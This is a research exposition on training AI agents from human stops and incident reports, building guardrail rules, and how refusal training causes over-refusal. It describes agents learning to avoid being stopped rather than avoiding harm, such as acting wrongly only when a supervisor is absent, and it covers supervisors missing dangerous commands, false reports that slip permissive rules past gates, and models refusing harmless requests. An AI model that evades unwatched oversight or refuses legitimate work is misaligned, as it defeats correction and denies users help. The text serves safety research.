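### What a stop leaves out

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) expresses the meaning of an emergency stop as an inequality. If R is the total reward of a sequence of steps in the supervisor's eyes, a stop after step t implies:

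R(steps up to t) ≥ R(the whole path)

A supervisor who stops an agent expects the rest of its path to do at least as much harm as good. That judgment covers only the remaining steps, so it doesn't identify the earlier step that led the agent there. It also doesn't show how serious the harm would be, since stopping a salary leak produces the same signal as stopping a clumsy email. Nobody sees what would have happened without the stop, so a needless stop looks the same as a necessary one.

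The paper proves that comparisons between complete paths narrow down the possible rewards more than stops do. For similar reasons, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends using stops only to supplement other feedback.

Users sometimes stop an AI to change their request rather than to object to its behavior. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents on interruptions in which the user adds to, revises or withdraws a request.

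### The 2017 experiments

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents that never caused a catastrophe, even while learning. They used three Atari games and chose a catastrophe for each: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game and blocked every catastrophic action. Each time, a safe action replaced the blocked one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over the job permanently.

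In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without a single catastrophe. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had trained to seek catastrophes. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. After 16 million frames, the agent found a corner of the screen where an early Blocker failed to recognize the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

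Penalties without blocking didn't work as well. Agents that received only penalties continued to cause catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, this happened because the agent forgot what it had learned about the penalty as it continued to learn, and had to make the mistake again.

The main obstacle was labor. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. Supervising an agent that behaved that well from the start would have taken 110 days. For the office agent, one request in 500 is unacceptable and a reviewer needs two minutes per request, so collecting 120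 unacceptable ones would take 2,000 hours.

The experiments also covered only catastrophes that a last-second change could prevent. Saunders and colleagues note that a player who loses a point in Pong may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier, when a supervisor would have seen nothing to block.

### Learning from the timing of a stop

In another line of research, agents copy what a person does after taking over. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLIF* that a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver will learn to brake late, when it would do better to avoid the situation altogether.

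Their method, RLIF, assigns a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step. Reinforcement learning then favors behavior that leads to fewer interventions, so the person has to recognize trouble but doesn't need to handle it well. In a simulated walking task, the supervisor's walking scored about 20 on a scale where 100 is expert level. RLIF reached 103, while the copying methods scored 20 or less. When the interventions came at random moments, RLIF scored only 19, so most of the useful information was in their timing. With a real person supervising, a robot arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole every time.

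More recent systems also try to automate the supervisor. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to take over from a robot, with a human as backup. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) does something similar for coding agents and reports that its supervisor raised task completion with three models. Higher task completion doesn't show that the supervisor would catch harmful actions.

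### Spreading the blame over steps

Credit assignment means working out which steps led to an outcome. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) applies it to violations, using labels that cover a whole run or its beginning. If a run was acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the violation occurred in steps 21 to 40. The model estimates how much each step lowers the chance that the run is still acceptable, and turns that drop into a cost. The method collects new labels as the agent learns, which isn't possible when a developer has only old logs.

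Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, designed a method for old logs. Each recorded run has a total cost C of 1 if it ended in a stop and 0 if it didn't. The method has three stages:

1. Train a neural network to predict the total cost from the steps so far. Call the prediction after step t Ĉₜ.
2. Charge each step for the change in the prediction, Ĉₜ − Ĉₜ₋₁, starting from zero. Add any remaining difference, C minus the final prediction, to the last step.
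3. Train an agent on the same logs to collect reward while keeping these costs under a limit.

The costs of each run add up to its original total, even if the predictions are poor. Gelo and colleagues use this to prove that the best policy stays the same. The method helps in practice because a network learns more easily from costs along the way than from a single cost at the end. However, the proof assumes no discounting. With a discount factor below 1, moving a cost to an earlier step also gives it more weight.

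Suppose an employee asks the office agent to send a contract to Sam. One Sam works in the legal department and another at a supplier, and the agent picks the wrong one at step 2. A supervisor notices only at step 5, when the agent tries to send the email. The predictions in this table are invented.

| Step | Predicted chance of a stop | Blame the last step | Blame all equally | Redistribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
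| 1. Reads the request | 0.02 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 2. Picks the supplier's Sam | 0.62 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3. Opens the contract | 0.65 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 4. Writes the email | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 5. Tries to send it | 0.90 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Penalizing only the last step discourages sending, even though sending would have been fine with the right Sam. Reinforcement learning can gradually trace the penalty back to step 2, but it may need many runs.

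Blaming every step equally penalizes the agent as much for reading the request as for choosing the wrong person. More data also helps with this problem. If 10 of 100 emails end in a stop because of this mistake, the average penalty is 0.02 for the routine steps and 0.20 for the wrong choice.

Redistribution assigns 60% of the blame to step 2. It can do this only if the logs contain enough similar runs for the network to learn that picking an outside recipient often leads to a stop. Step 5 still gets 0.30, partly because the network didn't predict the stop with certainty.

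If a supervisor instead corrects the address and lets the email go out, the run counts as a success, and rewarding every step would reward choosing the wrong Sam. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) avoids this problem in robots by crediting the outcome only to what the robot does after the person hands back control.

Language models can sometimes find the faulty step themselves. In *InT* (2026), a model checked its own failed reasoning and proposed a replacement for one wrong step, which helped it solve problems it had previously failed. This worked best when the model could see a reference solution, which office requests rarely include.

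### How well redistribution worked

Gelo and colleagues tested their method on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a spherical danger zone. For each task they recorded 5,000 runs, including runs by agents trained to pursue reward and ignore safety. An automatic checker, standing in for a human supervisor, cut off each run at the first violation. On the highway, a violation meant coming within 0.2 units of another vehicle.

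They compared redistribution with three other methods that used the same learning algorithm. One ignored safety, another used only the single cost at the stop, and the third used a classifier that scored how closely each step resembled steps from unsafe runs. Redistribution cut violation rates roughly fivefold. On the highway, its reward wasn't significantly different from that of the agent that ignored safety (p = 0.35), although a comparison of so few training runs could miss a moderate loss. Redistribution also held up better than the other two safety methods when the researchers moved the stops by up to 15 steps or reversed the labels on 20% of the runs.

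The researchers caution that the method finds statistical associations, so it identifies risky situations rather than the actions that cause harm. If half of the requests that give only a first name end in a stop, the predicted probability of a stop will jump to 0.5 when the agent reads "Sam." The method will then assign half the blame to reading the request, although the agent did nothing wrong at that step.

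The cost limit also affects how useful the agent is. Under a strict limit, the simulated car kept far from other vehicles and then left the highway.

### Avoiding harm or avoiding the stop

An agent that learns to avoid being stopped may not learn to do its job or to avoid harm. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, analyze this formally. They let φ(s, a) be the probability that a supervisor intervenes when the agent takes action a in state s. The intervention rate is:

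I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is how often a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The possible values of d form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Because I is linear in d, the policies with the fewest interventions form a face of this polytope, which may be a single corner or a large flat side.

If the supervisor stops every departure from the best policy, the face contains only that policy. But if the supervisor objects to just one bad action, the face contains many policies, some of them useless. The researchers measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on the face.

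The office agent could avoid every stop by sending only correct emails, by sending no emails, or by sending wrong ones only when the supervisor is in a meeting. All three policies have an intervention rate of zero, so the rate gives no reason to prefer the first.

Pronovost and colleagues' main theorem shows how an algorithm chooses among such policies, assuming that at least one policy avoids all interventions. Suppose the algorithm minimizes interventions plus a small penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. As the penalty's weight shrinks to zero, this is equivalent to restricting the agent to policies that avoid interventions and giving it a reward of log π₀(a | s), plus a bonus for randomness. RLIF has no informative reference policy, which amounts to setting that reward to zero. The researchers' method, RIFT, uses the agent's policy from before the interventions began as its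 reference, so it favors whatever the agent already tended to do.

In one experiment with a simulated lunar lander, the supervisor was a rule that intervened when the craft descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, while RIFT learned to land. But RIFT works only if the earlier policy contains useful information about the task. When the earlier policy had been trained only to avoid interventions, RIFT's success rate stayed near 50%.

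RIFT doesn't supply prohibitions that the supervisor left out. When the rules covered only the craft's horizontal movement, its failures were crashes into the ground. Similarly, an office agent that already sends careless emails when nobody is watching would have no reason to stop.

Even the way software records a stop can teach an agent to avoid supervision. When Pronovost and colleagues treated each stop as the end of the task, the lander learned to avoid interventions above all else. The penalty for an intervention was zero, but a stop cut off all future reward, which had the same effect as a penalty. They solved this by having the algorithm estimate the value of continuing from the point where the supervisor stopped the run.

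### Stops that come late, early or not at all

Real supervisors respond to more than the agent's latest action. *Q-OIL* (2026) analyzed human takeovers and found that the agent's actions just before a takeover were about as close to the best available as its actions at other times, but that takeovers followed periods in which progress had stalled or reversed. RLIF's −1 would therefore often penalize a step no worse than the others. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) also found that the timing of corrections depends on the path so far, and that many corrections come very late, when little of the task is left to learn from.

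Pronovost and colleagues simulated several kinds of supervisor error on the lunar lander. The table shows the share of landings that succeeded.

| Supervisor's error | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No error (delay experiment) | 62% | 99% |
| Stops come 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| False stops in 99% of otherwise good runs | 59% | 61% |
| Misses 99% of the moments that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |

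False stops hurt RIFT most because they end a run before anyone can see what would have followed. A supervisor who stops the office agent whenever it opens a salary file will never learn whether it would have used the file properly.

The result for missed stops is less reassuring than it looks, because the simulated supervisor missed stops at random. If the agent repeated a bad action often enough, the supervisor would eventually stop it. But a person who doesn't recognize a certain kind of leak will miss it every time, so the agent will never receive a penalty for it.

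RLIF also gives the same reward of 0 to a step nobody watched and a step a careful supervisor accepted. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) pointed out that people respond to only some of an agent's actions, that some people respond far more often than others, and that many leave before training ends. On Claude Code, new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. In those sessions, the lack of an objection to a command is weak evidence that the command was acceptable.

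An agent that asks before acting gets an explicit answer, but people may answer out of habit. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The testers in the company's experiment usually missed the dangerous command, so a Blocker trained on their decisions would estimate only a 13.6% chance that a person would block it. If the Blocker stopped only actions it rated above 50%, it would allow the command every time.

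The decisions are still informative because users reject only about 3% of prompts overall. A Blocker with a threshold of 8% might separate dangerous commands from routine ones, just as Saunders and colleagues set a low threshold to avoid missing catastrophes. But it would also block routine commands that people often reject for reasons other than danger, so developers should ask users why they rejected a command.

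Developers should also log whether anyone was watching and leave unwatched steps unlabeled. They can estimate how many dangerous actions supervisors miss by planting harmless copies, as Anthropic's experiment did with its test command. If supervisors catch 14% of the planted actions and stop 14 real ones, the agent probably attempted about 100. That estimate assumes the real actions are as easy to spot as the planted ones. If they are harder to spot, as the choice of the wrong Sam was, the true number is higher.

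## Turning failure reports into rules

Each stop or incident report covers a single event, but a guardrail has to handle cases nobody has reported yet. A developer can retrain the model to refuse more, or leave it unchanged and add guardrail rules, which people can read and change quickly. The hard part is deciding how broadly each rule should apply.

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) found that when a language model wrote safety checks for a simulated household robot, some were too narrow and others too broad. One check covered only putting a metal fork in a microwave, so it missed other dangerous objects. Another warned only that a microwave may cause a fire, so it could also flag a robot heating a potato.

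The office agent's developer has the same problem. A user reports that the agent sent a salary file to an outside contractor. The developer could ban sending salary files to contractors, sending personnel data outside the company, or sending anything outside the company. Any of these rules would have prevented the incident. But the company's payroll firm is also an outsider and needs the salary file every month.

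### Broad rules, local rules and a confidence gate

Kim and colleagues designed LiSA for guardrails that developers can't keep retraining. The guardrail is a small language model. LiSA improves it by adding written rules to its prompt, while the model itself stays fixed.

At the end of each day, a stronger language model reads the newly reported mistakes and writes up to three broad rules, each recommending that the guardrail allow or refuse. Software then merges rules with similar meanings. In the tests, one broad rule allowed people in confidential roles to share public or non-sensitive information.

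Broad rules fail where similar cases need different decisions. LiSA therefore groups similar reported cases. When a group contains both acceptable and unacceptable cases, LiSA writes a local rule for each kind, listing the details that distinguish it from the other. One group was about telling other people that a man named Ben had attended a public lecture. This was acceptable if the lecture was an ordinary talk, but not if it was a fringe group's event.

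The possible gain from local rules depends on how mixed the cases are. If a broad rule covers a share P of all cases, and a share η of those should be refused, then splitting the rule can prevent at most this share of errors:

P × min(η, 1 − η)

Suppose a ban on sending personnel data outside the company covers 100 of the office agent's requests, of which 70 are unacceptable and 30 are legitimate transfers to the payroll firm. Refusing all 100 would be wrong in 30 cases, and local rules could fix up to all of those errors. If all 100 requests were unacceptable, local rules would have nothing to fix.

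LiSA also holds back broad rules that have little evidence behind them. It counts the reports that support a rule (s) and those that contradict it (c). It starts by treating every accuracy the rule could have, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, so the updated estimate is a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. The rule's confidence is a low quantile of that distribution, which the true accuracy probably exceeds. With no contradictions, the quantile at level δ is δ^(1/(s + 1)).

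| Confirmations | Contradictions | Observed accuracy | Confidence at the 10% quantile | Confidence at the 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

A rule with one confirmation and a rule with ten both have perfect observed accuracy if no report contradicts them, but their confidence at the 10% quantile is 0.32 and 0.81, respectively. Kim and colleagues use the stricter 5% quantile and a threshold of 0.55, so a rule needs five confirmations if no report contradicts it and seven if one does.

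They also prove an upper limit on the expected error of a rule that passes the gate, but at these settings the limit is 50%, no better than chance. The formula itself gives a more useful figure, an expected error of about 14% for a rule with five confirmations and no contradictions.

Local rules skip the gate because it would tend to remove the exceptions they record. If no broad rule passes the gate and no local rule matches a request, the guardrail evaluates the request without either kind of rule.

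The gate is weaker in practice than the formula suggests because a new rule's first confirmations come from the same reports that produced it. LiSA also counts every report in the day's batch as confirming a rule if the two have the same label, whatever the report was about. If the office agent's developer processed a month's 58 reports as one batch, every new broad rule that recommended refusing would start with 12 confirmations and 46 contradictions and fail the gate, while every one that recommended allowing would start with the reverse and pass. A safer count would include only later reports about cases that the rule covers.

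### How well LiSA worked

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use with three benchmarks. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ test privacy decisions, and AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The guardrail decided 50 or 60 cases a day, and LiSA then received the correct label for every mistake. The researchers measured performance on separate cases that never produced reports.

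LiSA scored highest on all three benchmarks. The table shows the average F1 on the last day, including tests in which the researchers flipped some of the reported labels at random.

| Method | Correct labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with no memory | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Safety checklist (AGrail) | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Stored past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
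| Broad rules only (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Broad rules alone did well when the labels were correct but lost most of their advantage when 20% of the labels were wrong, because one false report can produce a rule that affects many later decisions. A mislabeled stored case affects the guardrail's decisions only on similar requests.

With correct labels, the local rules affected F1 more than the gate did. Removing the rules lowered F1 from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the gate lowered it only to 0.959 but made results vary about twice as much between runs. The gate had a larger effect when 20% of labels were flipped. Removing it then lowered F1 from 0.917 to 0.854, and replacing it with a simpler gate that used observed accuracy lowered F1 to 0.883.

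The quality of the model that wrote the rules also mattered. When the small guardrail model wrote them, F1 fell to 0.915 even with correct labels.

### Editing a rule to fix its mistakes

LiSA's rules are sentences, and a language model has to decide each time whether a sentence applies. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, avoid this by building rules from predicates, which are yes-or-no tests that programmers write in code. One predicate checks whether a command deletes files, for example, and another whether a robot is near a hazard. AutoSpec starts with rules that experts have written and improves them using recorded runs that people have labeled safe or unsafe. It repeats four steps:

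1. Apply the current rules to every labeled run and collect the mistakes.
2. Find a small combination of predicates that separates the unsafe runs the rules missed from the safe runs they flagged.
3. Use those predicates to propose edits, such as adding a condition, adding an exception, dropping a condition or adding a new rule.
4. Test each edited set of rules on all the labeled runs, keep the best one, and stop if none is an improvement.

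The second step uses inductive logic programming, which learns logical formulas from examples. The technique favors formulas with few predicates, which keeps the rules readable and makes them less likely to fit coincidences in the data.

Ma and colleagues give the example of a rule that flags any program that makes a network call. It wrongly flagged nine safe scripts that were using a package manager, a tool for installing software. It also missed a program that stole login credentials, because that program reached the network in a way the predicate didn't detect. AutoSpec changed the rule in two rounds:

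- **Original:** flag a network call.
- **After round 1:** flag a network call, *unless it comes from a package manager*.
- **After round 2:** also flag a program that reads credentials and contacts an outside host.

The exception raised the share of correct flags to 75%. The same kind of edit would let the office agent send salary files to the payroll firm, if someone had written a predicate that recognizes the firm.

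The researchers tested AutoSpec on 291 runs, 191 by coding agents and 100 by simulated household robots. The experts' rules for code raised 31 false alarms, while their rules for robots missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs. AutoSpec raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.98 for code and from 0.49 to 0.93 for robots. It needed four rounds for code. For robots, it stopped at the five-round limit while its score was still rising.

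These scores probably overstate how well the rules would work on new cases. The reported counts for robots include all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, so at least some of those runs probably helped to shape the rules. In a separate test, the researchers learned rules from 70% of the runs and applied them to the rest, with F1 scores of 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. The code test was also easier than real use in one respect, because a language model had written the safe programs to resemble the unsafe ones without triggering the security predicates, and AutoSpec builds its rules from such predicates.

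The search for useful predicates contributed most of the improvement. When the researchers replaced inductive logic programming with a simpler ranking of predicates, F1 on the runs used for learning fell from 0.98 to 0.20 for code and from 0.93 to 0.76 for robots.

### Checking a new rule against the old ones

A rule that fixes one report can contradict an existing rule or break decisions that used to be right. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) checks for both problems before a new rule takes effect. A language model first turns each action into a form with eight fields, including the data, the recipient, the purpose and the authorization, and each field allows only values from a fixed list. A second language model proposes changes to the rules, and ordinary software checks them.

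Two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions and some possible action would match both. Suppose the office agent's guardrail has a rule against sending confidential data to outside recipients, and a new rule allows any transfer for payroll. Sending a salary file to the outside payroll firm would match both. Because the fields and values are fixed, the software can find this conflict before any such request arrives. It rejects the proposed set of rules and returns the example to the language model, which could then add "unless the purpose is payroll" to the older rule.

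VEPA doesn't ban changes that undo earlier correct decisions, but it counts them against a proposal. Each proposal gets a repair score for how well it handles the reported failures and a preservation score for how well it handles cases that the old rules decided correctly. VEPA considers up to 30 proposals per update and picks the one whose lower score is highest. These figures are invented:

| Proposal | Repair | Preservation | Lower score |
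|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all outside sharing | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ban confidential data outside, except for payroll | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Ban salary files to one contractor | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

VEPA would choose the middle proposal, even though it breaks some decisions that were right before.

Rules that pass these checks must also pass an evidence gate. VEPA activates a rule when the median estimate of its error rate is at most 5%, which takes 13 confirmations without a contradiction, or about 32 with one. This gate is stricter than LiSA's, but a median leaves an almost even chance that the true error rate is above 5%. Being 95% confident that it is not would take 58 confirmations without a contradiction. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that the evidence may include cases that helped produce the rule, which makes the rule look more reliable than it is.

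On a mixture of three agent-safety benchmarks, with the correct label revealed for a random half of the cases, VEPA reached an F1 of 0.86 and LiSA 0.80. These scores cover only cases that VEPA's active rules could decide, but VEPA also led on the full set when a language model decided the rest. After the updates, VEPA got 3.8% of previously correct cases wrong, compared with 8.5% for LiSA. Removing the software checks lowered F1 by 0.13, and removing the evidence gate lowered it by 0.03.

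VEPA can't express a distinction that its fields leave out, such as whether a poster is ready to show. The language model that fills in the fields can also make mistakes, and the software checks can't catch them.

### Writing a rule after one incident

LiSA and VEPA require several confirmations before a general rule takes effect. Xiao and colleagues' system, AIR, writes a rule as soon as an incident occurs. Developers first describe in plain language what counts as an incident and how to respond. After each relevant action, the agent checks whether an incident has occurred. If so, it limits the damage, repairs what it can, ends the task, and writes a guardrail rule to prevent a repeat. Writing the rule took 36 to 94 seconds on average, depending on the type of agent.

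In one example, a coding agent preparing a report on a computer's configuration copies a system file of user accounts into an unprotected folder. The agent deletes the copy and writes a rule that blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into user folders. The rule is applied to the agent's plan before it acts, whereas the incident check detects harm that has already happened. The rule also covers more than the incident, including many system files that are harmless to copy.

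The researchers tested whether such rules prevented further incidents by running the same tasks three times and letting AIR add or revise rules after each incident.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household robot | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Computer use | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine rules were enough to stop all 54 incidents in the coding tasks, so each rule evidently covered several. But the rules were tested on repeats of the same risky tasks, and a rule that blocked everything would also have prevented every incident. In a separate test of 85 safe tasks, AIR never mistook ordinary work for an incident, but Xiao and colleagues don't report how often the rules written after incidents blocked legitimate plans.

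### What each method needs

| Method | Evidence | What people write in advance | What a language model does | What decides whether a rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | Corrected mistakes, ideally of both kinds | Very little | Writes the broad rules and applies all rules | A language model |
| AutoSpec | Runs labeled safe and unsafe | Starting rules and 16 to 24 predicates per field of use | Nothing | Code |
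| VEPA | Labeled actions, both allowed and refused | The fields and their possible values | Fills in the fields and proposes rules | Code, once the fields are filled in |
| AIR | One detected incident | Incident checks and responses | Detects incidents, then writes and applies rules | The agent itself |

People can read the rules from all four methods, but they can't always predict a rule's effect by reading it. An auditor can run an AutoSpec rule on an old case and see which predicate triggered it. With LiSA or AIR, the auditor also has to know how a language model will interpret the rule's wording.

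Ma and colleagues asked 10 practitioners to compare AutoSpec's rules with a language model's explanations of its own safety decisions. On a five-point scale, they gave the rules 4.97 for ease of understanding and the explanations 3.45. The gap was wider for ease of correction, at 4.83 versus 2.73. Several practitioners could follow the model's reasoning but doubted that changing its instructions would fix one error without causing another.

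For the office agent, the choice depends largely on how well programmers can describe its work in advance. File types, recipients and permissions fit VEPA's fields or AutoSpec's predicates. A rule about whether a colleague would mind someone seeing a draft is easier to write as an ordinary sentence. A developer may therefore need a few formal rules for serious leaks and a language model for the rest.

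### Rules built on one-sided reports

All of these tests gave the systems better evidence than the office agent's developer has. LiSA received a report for every mistake, whereas the office agent's users report only 58 of its 1,040 mistakes, or 5.6%. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) revised a set of explicit safety rules after every task and cut unsafe outcomes from 28.4% to 18.0%, while the share of tasks completed rose from 43.8% to 75.2%. But it received the benchmark's own evaluation of each task.

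Nguyen and colleagues came closer to the office agent's conditions when they revealed only 5% of labels. VEPA's F1 was 0.79 in that test, and LiSA's was 0.74. But those labels were a random sample that included correct decisions, whereas users' reports can leave out whole categories of harm. None of these methods can confirm a rule without evidence about the cases it covers.

Rules also pass the gates slowly when reports are rare. If two of the office agent's 12 monthly harm reports concern salary files, a rule about those files will take three months to get the five confirmations LiSA requires and seven months to get the 13 VEPA requires. Once the rule works, the reports stop, because nobody has a reason to complain about a correct refusal. Users may still dispute the rule's mistakes, so a useful rule could get contradictions and few new confirmations.

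If the developer counted silence as approval, VEPA's check on earlier decisions would weigh against rules that prevent unreported harms. Suppose a new rule would have blocked 40 of last month's shares, and 20 of those were leaks, but users reported only two. The check would count the 38 unreported shares as correct decisions that the rule would undo, when only 20 were correct.

Errors from reporters who mistake a preference for a safety problem are harder to handle than random ones. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, five reports on the same subject have about a one in 3,000 chance of all being wrong. But five employees who find it embarrassing when the agent shares slides with typos may all report it as a leak. Because their reports agree, the resulting rule passes LiSA's gate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may have systematic errors like this, which their random flips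 don't reproduce.

People can exploit the same weakness by filing false reports. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail in which each memory entry pairs the conditions for blocking a request with those for permitting a similar harmless one. Deliberately corrupting this memory changed the share of attacks that succeeded by less than one percentage point. In the main tests on AgentHarm, the guardrail refused 7% to 14% of harmless requests, compared with 28% to 85% for earlier guardrails. The pairing limits how far a ban can extend to harmless requests, but it requires a harmless counterpart for every harmful case, which users' reports rarely include.

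Nguyen and colleagues concentrated false labels on prompt injection cases, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. With 10% of those labels corrupted, VEPA still reached an F1 of 0.83, about 0.05 above LiSA. A real attacker might do more damage by targeting a single rule. Five false reports that the agent should have sent salary files to a certain address could get a permissive rule through LiSA's gate, and 13 could get one through VEPA's if the rule passed the other checks. Counting only one report per person would make this harder. Both systems also let developers set a higher threshold for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them, but neither team tested whether this helps.

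The developer could get better evidence from the office agent's own logs than by waiting for more reports. Before activating the salary rule, the developer could apply it to last month's requests and ask a reviewer to read the 40 shares it would have blocked. At two minutes each, this would take 80 minutes and produce labeled examples of both acceptable and unacceptable shares. If the 20 legitimate files all went to the payroll firm, the reviewer would also have found the exception the rule needs. Formal rules are quick to test this way. Once a language model has filled in the fields, VEPA takes about 0.25 milliseconds to apply a rule to an action, or 25 seconds for 100,000 requests. The test only covers harms that someone has already noticed, so the reviewer should also read some randomly chosen files.

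## Setting the line between answering and refusing

Guardrail rules don't change the model itself. Most developers also train the model to refuse, usually by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals. This training makes the model safer, but it also makes it refuse acceptable requests that resemble harmful ones.

Some over-refusal is worth accepting. Suppose a request has probability p of being unacceptable and a missed harm is k times as bad as an over-refusal. Answering then has an expected cost of pk and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − p, so a developer should want the model to refuse when:

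p > 1 / (1 + k)

If answering a harmful request is 19 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the model should refuse any request with more than a 5% chance of being harmful, even one that is 90% likely to be fine. But developers can't set this line directly through refusal training, because it shifts with the examples in the training set, sometimes much further than they intended.

### How refusal training moves the line

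In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked this shift in three small open models. They trained each one on 20,000 ordinary exchanges and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. As training went on, the models refused more of both the harmful prompts and the harmless look-alikes. The two larger models ended up responding safely to over 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of the look-alikes. Partway through training, the smallest model assigned a probability of about 10% to refusing even ordinary requests, such as describing how a hurricane forms.

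Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse far more harmless ones. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, using only examples of refusals. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9% to 85%, and its rate of unsafe responses on general safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts with alarming words or topics, its refusal rate rose from 2% to 74%.

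One explanation for over-refusal is that training sets contain many harmful examples and few harmless ones that resemble them. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* that the direction in which each example pushes the model's weights (its gradient) matters as well as the number of examples. Refusals are repetitive, so harmful examples push the weights in much the same direction and their effects add up, while the effects of more varied helpful answers partly cancel out.

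In an example with invented similarities, 200 changes of length 1 combine into a change of length 179 if their average cosine similarity is 0.8 (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but only 14 if it is 0. A training set with equal numbers of refusals and answers can therefore still favor refusal if the refusals produce more similar changes.

Chen and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients of harmful examples were similar to one another and concentrated in a few directions, while those of harmless look-alikes were more dispersed. They also compared the harmful gradients with the gradients from refusing each look-alike and from answering it correctly. The harmful gradients were closer to the refusal gradients.

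Let m be the log-probability of refusing a look-alike minus the log-probability of answering it. A small training step of size η on harmful examples changes m by approximately:

η × (g_refuse − g_answer) · g_harmful

When the harmful gradient overlaps more with refusing than with answering, this change is positive, so learning to refuse a harmful request also pushes the look-alike toward refusal, even if every training label is correct.

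The researchers also plotted the model's internal representations of the prompts. Harmful prompts and look-alikes were distinguishable at layer 13 of 32 but increasingly overlapped in later layers. This suggests that the model has the information to tell them apart but later makes less use of it. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences, though, so this is weaker evidence than the gradients.

### How a word becomes the cue

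"How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill my neighbor?" form a matched pair. The first is about ending a computer program and the second is about harming a person, so a model has to look past the word "kill" to tell them apart.

Ordinary refusal training gives a model little reason to look beyond violent words when judging whether a request is harmful. Suppose a training set has 100 harmful requests, 95 of which contain a violent word, and 1,000 harmless requests, only two of which do. A model that refuses whenever it sees a violent word will handle 1,093 of the 1,100 requests correctly, or 99.4%, but it will also refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.

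Now suppose the developer adds a harmless request with the same violent word for each of the 95 harmful ones. The model's rule gets all 95 new requests wrong, and its accuracy falls to 91.5%. Only 95 of the 192 requests with a violent word are now harmful, so the word alone is a poor sign of harm. To do better, the model has to learn from what the user wants to kill.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether real models learn cues like this. A typical refusal contains a stock statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request," and a reason. Kim and Kim trained a model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals that gave only the reason. They then trained five variants, each with the stock statement added only when the request contained a particular word: "drug," "kill," "money," "steal" or "shoot."

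Each model received 50 harmless questions for each of five words. The reasons-only model answered 44 of the "shoot" questions, and the variant that linked "shoot" to the stock statement answered 36. For "kill," the drop was only from 41 to 38, which could be chance. But for all five words, the variant that linked the word to the statement answered the fewest of that word's questions. If the link had no effect, this would happen about once in 3,000 experiments.

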